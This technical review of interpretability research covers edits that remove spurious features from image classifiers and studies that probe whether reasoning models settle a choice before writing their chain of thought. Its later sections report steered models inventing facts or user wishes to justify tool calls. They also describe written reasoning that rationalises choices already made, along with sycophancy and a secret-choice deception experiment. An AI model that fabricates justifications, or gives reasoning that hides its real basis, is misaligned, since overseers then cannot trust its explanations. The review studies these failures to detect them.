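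On Waterbirds, the mask covers everything except the bird, so a person or a program has to find the bird before the classifier is corrected. Last-layer retraining doesn't need this help with new images, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven. Errors in the mask also lower accuracy. In a separate test, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with exact masks. Removing patches that made up 40% of the mask lowered it to 70.7%, while enlarging the mask by 40% lowered it only to 80.9%, so a mask that is slightly too large is safer than one with gaps.

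The method also assumes that the cue has a location in the image and that removing it leaves the correct label unchanged. So it would not suit a photograph's overall style, or a part that defines the class, such as a bird's wings.

### Lasting changes to the weights

An edit to the weights needs no extra network or mask when the classifier runs. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, a method published in December 2025, uses SAE features to decide which weights in the final layer to change. Flovik trained an SAE on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten ImageNet classes, looked for features with a high average activation on one class, and checked which parts of the images activated them. The edit then scales each weight from unit j to a class:

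w′_j = w_j · max(0, 1 − α|d_j|)

Here d_j is unit j's entry in the feature's dictionary direction. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature. If the bird classifier's SAE has a water feature along the second unit, an α of 0.5 halves the weight on water from 2 to 1. The lakeside landbird's margin falls to −0.3, which corrects its label. Unlike steering, halving the weight also halves the effect of exchanging a lake for a forest.

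However, the formula changes everything a unit contributes, not only the part due to the chosen feature. In the rotated bird classifier, water lies equally along the first two units, so both weights shrink by the same factor. The contributions of the wings and the water then shrink together, and the margin approaches 0 without changing sign. The edit works best on features that do not share units with other features.

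In Flovik's network, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other nine classes. Another feature responded to towers, both on churches and on petrol pumps with a tower-like shape. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, and strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. According to Flovik, the network recognises some older, column-shaped pumps by this feature, but can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass. Someone who named the feature from pictures of churches would therefore have missed that petrol pumps depend on it most. Accuracy on chain saws moved slightly in the opposite direction to accuracy on petrol pumps, so the network apparently treats towers as evidence against a chain saw.

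Flovik also calculates how strong an edit must be to reduce a class's logit, without its constant, to zero. For weak edits, this threshold is approximately

α_crit ≈ Σ w_j h_j / Σ |d_j| w_j h_j

The same calculation on the lakeside landbird's margin gives 0.9/2.4 = 0.375. A low threshold means the decision relies heavily on one feature. With several classes, the label can change before the logit reaches zero, because another class's logit only has to exceed it. The approximation was reasonable for the ResNet-18 but poor for a vision transformer.

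Steering with the same SAE feature suppressed a class about as well as the weight edit did. ROME, a weight edit first developed to change facts in language models, also worked about as well. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the SAE's features overlapped more between classes, and strong edits did more damage to other classes. Steering with those features showed nearly the same pattern, so the quality of the features seems to limit the result more than the choice of edit.

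SALVE needs images to find its features. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edited CLIP in March 2026 without any. They worked on the matrix that determines what information an attention head copies from one token to another, and split it into a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far a token's vector lies along u, multiplies the result by the singular value σ, and adds that amount of v to the output. Setting σ to 0 removes that term without changing the rest of the head. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, Gentile and colleagues could describe each v with a few phrases whose text vectors add up to roughly the direction of v. For example, one v matched "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". A language model then picked out the vectors whose phrases were about backgrounds.

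They tested the edited model on Waterbirds, where CLIP classifies each photograph by comparing it with descriptions of the classes.

| Removed from CLIP | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Background-related singular vectors | 82.7% | 70.6% |
| Equally many random singular vectors | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads related to backgrounds | 81.8% | 68.0% |

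The gain is large for an edit that uses no images or training, but performance on the worst group is still much lower than that of classifiers trained on birds. The approach was far less effective against nudity and violence. Given an unsafe image, the edited model returned the matching safe caption among its first ten results 40.4% of the time, compared with 38.9% before the edit. For unsafe text queries, the rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. Deleting a vector with a plausible name may therefore not remove the concept.

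*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes a weight edit that needs a few clean images but no exact mask of the cue. After the edit, attribution maps for a classifier that had relied on a Firefox logo looked like those for images without the logo. These maps are evidence that the classifier relied less on the logo, but changing the logo and measuring the margin would test this directly.

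Removing features can also leave the last layer's weights poorly matched to the new representation. In SHIFT, a method that Shi and colleagues review, a person selects the SAE features that carry an unwanted cue and removes them from a text classifier. Retraining the last layer brought accuracy to 89.0% in a Pythia model and 92.9% in a Gemma model, compared with 91.9% and 93.1% for classifiers trained on balanced data. Without retraining, accuracy for Gemma was much lower. The experiment covered only one task and one cue.

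### Training a network to rely on other features

If every waterbird in the training data is over water, the labels are equally consistent with classifying birds and classifying backgrounds. No choice of final weights can then be justified by those labels alone. Reliance shaping, which Fel and colleagues published in November 2026, supplies the missing instruction through the network's own representations. During training, it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

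total loss = task loss + λ · average of ν², with ν = ∇s(h) · v

Here s is a logit or margin, v is the direction of the concept the network should ignore, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy classifier, the margin changes by 2 for each unit of background, so ν is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Training can lower the penalty by reducing the weight on the background, but the network then has to use the wings to keep the task loss low.

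Fel and colleagues tested this on their own version of Waterbirds, with 2,066 training images in which background and bird always matched. They estimated v from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without using the birds' class labels. After ordinary training, DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, had a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Various forms of the penalty at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The method still needed images of birds on the wrong background, but only to find the direction of the background, which took far fewer images than training.

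When all but the last layers were frozen, the choice of direction mattered more than the form of the penalty. Using a difference of means as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the weights of a logistic probe gave about 80%, consistent with the earlier results on steering.

Further training can also make the penalty ineffective. When Fel and colleagues held v fixed, the network came to encode the background along a new direction, where the penalty no longer applied. Recalculating v every 100 steps largely solved this problem. If ν also includes the activation, as in activation times gradient, the network can reduce ν by shrinking either the weight or the background value. For the lakeside landbird, ν is then 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. With this penalty, DINOv2 stopped encoding the background, whereas with the plain gradient it stopped using the background but kept it readable,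 so the concept could still be monitored.

When LEACE was used to erase the background at layer 9 during training, a linear probe at that layer detected the background little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe still had an AUROC above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

Reliance shaping can also apply a rule only in certain circumstances. For pictures of English springer spaniels, Fel and colleagues trained the final layers of an image classifier to rely on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears otherwise. An SAE supplied the features for the condition and the parts of the dog, so nobody had to mark them in each image. Covering parts of the pictures confirmed that the classifier followed the rule.

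A person does not always have to identify the shortcut. Chest drains treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier of X-rays may learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. When the drain and the disease always occurred together in the training data, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for training on balanced data. A language model scored how likely each SAE feature was to be a spurious cue, and penalties based on the features it selected matched the balanced classifier and in several cases exceeded it. However, each test group had only 25 patients, giving a standard error of about 10 points, so the evidence for an advantage over balanced training is weak.

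Fel and colleagues used the same method to reduce sycophancy in language models. While training OLMo 3, they penalised the effect of a sycophancy direction on the margin between preferred and rejected answers. The model kept nearly all the benefits of this training without becoming much more sycophantic. Filtering the data had barely helped, because a language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the examples. Only the penalty based on activation times gradient worked well here, although other forms of the penalty had succeeded on Waterbirds.

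### Checking an edit

An edit has to change the decisions that depended on the unwanted feature. The investigator should measure the margin and the label on inputs where the feature misleads the network, such as those in the group with the lowest accuracy. The investigator should then swap the feature to see whether the margin still changes with it.

The edit should also leave other decisions unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a way to test this for SAE features. For each class, the investigator removes the features selected for that class and measures the accuracy of probes for all the classes. Only the probe for the targeted class should get worse. An edit meant to reduce sycophancy might also make the model disagree with true statements. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims, and with the skeptic or judge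 vector it got the facts right in all 16 cases. This rules out widespread errors, but 16 claims are too few to detect a small increase.

The test inputs must not have been used in any step of designing the edit, including the choice of direction, layer and strength. Small overlaps are easy to miss. For example, Kelkar and colleagues repeated their experiment with several random divisions of the questions and combined the tuning results, so between 12% and 15% of the questions in each test set had helped to choose α in another division.

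Random edits of equal size show how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the network. In Gemma, random vectors lowered the sycophancy margin by only 0.15 on average, and the effects of the three critical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that. In Qwen, random vectors lowered the margin by 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the effects of the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that. Part of the reduction in Qwen may therefore have come from disturbing the network, regardless of direction. For a weight edit, the equivalent control is to remove the same number of random components, as Gentile and colleagues did with CLIP.

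Finally, the network may start relying on another shortcut. Wang and Lu could test this on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object predict the type of car.

| Cue that Evidence Reset removed | Worst-group accuracy | Residual, background | Residual, object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background | 68.1% | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Object | 65.8% | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| Both, at one layer | 78.3% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
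| Background first, then object | 80.1% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Removing one cue slightly increased the other's influence on average, but in 11.8% of cases the other cue's residual rose by more than 0.05. Removing both cues worked best when each had its own layer. This requires a mask for each cue, so the investigator must know that both exist. When an edit improves the worst group less than expected, the investigator should look for a second cue before making the first edit stronger.

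## Testing whether a language model has chosen before it reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a hidden state fixes the choice before the reasoning begins, the text can only justify that choice, though readers often take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Several studies from 2026 used probes and interventions to look for such early choices.

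### A choice spread over many forward passes

A model with access to tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, has to choose between calling a tool and replying in text, which is a classification with two classes. A multiple-choice question has four classes, usually the letters A to D. An image classifier answers in one forward pass, but a reasoning model runs a forward pass for each token it generates and may generate hundreds of tokens before the one that contains its choice. To find out whether the model has already chosen when the reasoning begins, researchers examine the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

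A probe that predicts the choice from a hidden state may have found any of three things:

- A leaning makes one choice more likely, but the reasoning can still change it.
- A settled decision fixes the choice, whatever the model writes next.
- An imminent word is the word that the model is about to write. It may name an option that the model will later reject.

The hidden state at the last prompt token depends only on the prompt. Models usually sample each new token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different choices. When it does, the hidden state before the reasoning cannot have determined the choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model had to make a secret choice and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the hidden state was also the same and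 could not contain a choice specific to that run. When the researchers put a particular choice into the conversation, two models could recover it in all 160 cases.

A probe can score highly even if the model is only leaning towards a choice before it reasons. Suppose that half of the prompts lead to a tool call in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%, so no prompt settles the choice. In 81% of pairs of one run with a tool call and one without, the run with the call comes from the 90% half and the other run from the 10% half. A probe that can tell the halves apart ranks these pairs correctly. In another 18% of pairs, both runs come from the same half, and these ties count as half correct. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

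### Reading a tool call before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (April 2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues looked for early tool-call decisions in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the available tools can't help. From BFCL, they combined requests that a tool could handle with requests that none of the tools fitted.

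The researchers trained logistic probes to predict whether the model would call a tool, with a separate probe for each sampled layer at each of nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it. Before the first reasoning token, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The scores dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by its end. The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

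The dip may occur because a token in mid-sentence is a poor place to read the model's choice, rather than because the model became less certain. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on single tokens in the middle of a chain of thought performed near chance, while probes that combined many tokens could predict the final answer.

The early scores also need a text-only baseline, because even before the model has chosen anything, a probe could detect that no tool fits the request. Mendi and Bent (2026) made this comparison in *Why2Speak* for a similar choice, in which Qwen3-8B read a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, probes predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a predictor that used only the text. After the reasoning, the probes reached 0.976.

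Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. At the same position in the prompt, probes on this version had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for predictions from the text. So the method can detect a decision at that position. But in this version, the decision was also the next word, which the hidden state has to encode anyway.

Probes that predict later events in a story may also be picking up information already in the text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), probes on four models could predict the type of event at least four events ahead, but they beat predictors based on the text so far only for the next event.

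How early an answer becomes readable depends on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used two-option questions to probe five models that had no special training in reasoning. Before the reasoning began, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 when the task was spotting anachronisms but only 0.69 to 0.88 when it was logical deduction, the task on which written reasoning improved accuracy most. Boppana and colleagues saw the same pattern in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models' answers to MMLU, a test that largely requires recall, were readable almost from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually.

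### Steering a tool call

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the two models using the difference between mean activations at the end of the prompt for tool calls and for other responses. They added this difference to produce tool calls and subtracted it to prevent them. They tested each direction on 100 new examples, and the table shows how many choices changed.

| Model and benchmark | Strengths | No tool to tool | Tool to no tool |
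|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 16%, 38%, 62% | 10%, 26%, 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 11%, 32%, 53% | 6%, 12%, 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 3%, 13%, 21% | 10%, 9%, 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 29%, 52%, 79% | 9%, 27%, 58% |

The control experiment steered the model with a true-or-false direction from an unrelated logic task, with activations of similar size. This changed none of the choices, so the flips depended on which direction was used.

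The experiment does not show when the steering had its effect. The researchers took the vector from the state before the reasoning, but they added it while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote, including those that began the tool call. The steering could therefore have changed the early state, the reasoning or the final step. A comparison with Qwen's non-reasoning mode suggests that the reasoning mattered. On When2Call at strength 12, steering produced tool calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without it, and prevented them in 49% with reasoning and 18% without it. If the steering had worked only through the early state, removing the reasoning should have made little difference.

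The reasoning usually changed along with the choice. In one example, the user wrote "play baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen replied that it could not play the song, but with steering, it reasoned that the user might have meant the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on 161 cases in which steering produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In 48, it identified an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, and dismissed it for a weak reason.

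Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation of a choice that the steering had already determined. The evidence fits that reading, but the steering may instead have changed the reasoning first, and the altered reasoning may then have led to the call. Most of these requests had no suitable tool or lacked information, so the model could hardly reason its way to a tool call without inventing or ignoring something. Of the 88 cases in which steering prevented a call and the judges agreed, 61 showed longer hesitation or wavering and only four showed invented support.

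Cox and colleagues also steered at every token, and they point out that part of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly toward the answer word. In some cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the model still gave the wrong answer, so steering did not always change the answer by changing the written reasoning. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, steering had a negligible effect even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9. To isolate the effect of the early state, researchers would have to change it at the end of the prompt without steering at any later token.

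### Whether the reasoning can still change the choice

Changing the text of the reasoning tests more directly whether a choice is settled. Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought in two ways for 50 correct answers per model and task. On anachronisms, replacing it with an ellipsis changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, depending on the model, so the models did not need the reasoning. But replacing it with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer changed 52% to 78%. Probes applied before the reasoning had predicted these models' answers almost perfectly, but those early answers were leanings that the models kept unless the text contradicted them.

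A model's own reasoning may seldom go against the answer it already leans towards. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off the reasoning of Qwen3 models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed at some point for only 32% of the questions, averaged over four kinds of task. About half of the multiple-choice answers never changed, and the choice between tools almost never changed. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. A forced answer shows what the model would choose if it had to stop there, but not whether different reasoning from that point would have led to another choice.

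When reasoning does produce the answer, it often does so in a single step. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced answers in the same way and looked for the sentence that most raised the model's confidence. The forced answers were stable after this sentence, which came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way through in GPT-OSS 20B. They left out problems that the models could solve without reasoning, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often a model has chosen from the start.

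They also corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning about competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers up to the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, while changing 20% of those after it left the answer unchanged in 95%. When half of the numbers were changed, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs respectively. The comparison is biased towards a smaller effect from the later changes, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary. Even so, changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model had not completely settled on its answer by the boundary.

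*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar order in agents that act in an environment. Their preference for an action sharpened gradually and typically stabilised well before they finished reasoning.

### The word about to come

In some experiments, the model's choice is the next word it writes. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) studied the choice between 15 invented tools. The prompt listed the tools and the request and then began the answer, so the model named a tool immediately, without reasoning first.

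Wu and colleagues computed a "tool vector" for each tool by averaging the hidden states at the last prompt token over two or three requests. To switch a call from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's vector from the second's and added 0.7 times the difference, once, at the last prompt token. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the steered model named the intended tool for 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of cases, and random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs.

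The failures arose because steering at the last layer can change only the first token of the answer. Four of the tools had names that began with "get", such as get_weather and get_news, and after "get" the model completed the name that suited the request. At that layer, simply raising the score of the new tool's first token worked at least as well as steering.

Wu and colleagues tested whether steering works only by raising the score of the new tool's name. They removed the part of the steering direction that raised this score and restored the vector's length. In the three models they examined closely, steering at the best middle layer still caused 92% to 100% of the switches, but steering at the last layer caused almost none. The middle layers therefore hold information about the tool that later layers turn into a name.

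Reading the tool from the state is less informative, because a separate model given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the tool vectors did. To test whether the vectors contained the model's own choice, the researchers shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. In Gemma 3 4B, the closest tool vector matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. In Qwen 3 4B, the two counts were equal.

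When a model reasons about several options, the next one it names can differ from its final choice. Han, Kim and Jeon used this difference in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026) to test what an answer probe detects. They gave two models artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and asked for written reasoning. They kept the correct runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, and took the hidden state just before that wrong name. They then trained two probes of the same design on these states, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer.

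| Model | Next candidate | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The chance levels differ because the next candidate is always a wrong one, which leaves one option fewer to guess from. Han and colleagues measure the difference between the two probes as

gap = (accuracy for next candidate − chance) − (accuracy for final answer − chance)

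For Qwen3.5-4B, the gap is 0.70. Probe accuracy for the final answer was also close to chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and reached 85.7% one token before. An investigator who probed only that last position could easily conclude that the model had already decided, when the probe was only detecting the word it was about to write.

A probe that is too weak might miss the final answer. To check this, Han and colleagues added a known signal for the correct candidate to the states and retrained the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7% with a tenth of the full signal and to 24.9% with a thirtieth. So the probe could detect even a faint signal of this form, but the model may encode its answer in another form.

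The order reversed in a second setting, where Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions after reasoning and the researchers used probes that combined all the tokens so far. At one layer, the probe for the next letter was 23 percentage points above its baseline, and the probe for the final answer was 63 points above its own. The final-answer probe could predict the answer before the model had mentioned any letter. On questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was not simply detecting the correct answer.

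The model, task, positions and type of probe all differ between the two settings, and the attempt to vary them separately failed because some of the probes did not learn. The puzzle result therefore cannot be treated as a general rule, but it shows that an answer probe needs a second target at the same position, tested on cases where the next option and the final answer differ.

Han and colleagues could not establish what the states cause. They planned to steer along the probe's gradient, and first checked whether this could change an answer at the point where the model writes it. Steering changed none of 400 answers. Because it failed there, it could not show anything about earlier positions, so they drew no conclusion from it.

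The researchers then replaced the model's state at layer 20, just before it named one candidate, with the state from just before another candidate in the same text. The model named the second candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This fits the idea that the swap changed the word the model was about to write but not its choice. But the researchers devised this test after the first had failed, and they had not decided in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as none.

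### A readable variable without control

A variable can also be readable and theoretically relevant without any sign that it affects the choice. Walsh and Barkett tested this in *Representation Without Control* (May 2026) using the realization effect, people's tendency to take more risk while a loss is only on paper and less once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett described paper and settled gains and losses to Gemma 3 4B, then asked how much it would bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and how much risk it preferred, from 1 to 5.

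They computed a direction at layer 18 as the difference of means over 756 pairs of prompts. The settled version had the higher value along this direction in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of pairs when the prompts asked for a bet. Steering along the direction hardly affected the bets. At four positive strengths, the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs, but the median change was zero. Steering the opposite way also raised the average, by 12 francs, although it should have lowered it if the direction controlled the bets. Pairs that differed more along the direction did not differ more in their bets.

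Steering at one layer and one token may have been too weak to test any use of the variable, which limits what this null result means. Walsh and Barkett also steered the model while it judged whether a gain or loss was on paper or settled, a judgment the direction should influence if it influences anything. Steering one way raised the share of "settled" judgments only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%.

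### What would establish each claim

The three claims need different evidence, and the tests for one can fail while those for another succeed.

| Claim | Readout | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning | Before the reasoning, a probe predicts the choice better than the text alone does | Changing only the state at the end of the prompt changes how often the model makes each choice over many runs |
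| Settled decision | Repeated runs from the same prompt almost always end in the same choice | The choice survives both missing and contrary reasoning, and a change to the early state reverses it |
| Imminent word | At one position, a probe predicts the next option named better than the final choice, on cases where they differ | A swap changes the next option named but not the final choice |

Getting the same answer in repeated runs doesn't show that a model chose it before reasoning, because the model could work out the same sum each time. Inserting reasoning that argues for a different answer separates the two cases, provided that filler of equal length serves as a control. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format. The content of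 the reasoning also had a modest effect.

Changing the state at the end of the prompt can also fail to reveal a decision the model has already made. Later tokens can still attend to the rest of the prompt, so the model may compute the same choice again from there. If the change has no effect, the investigator should extend it to more layers and prompt tokens before concluding that the model had not yet chosen.
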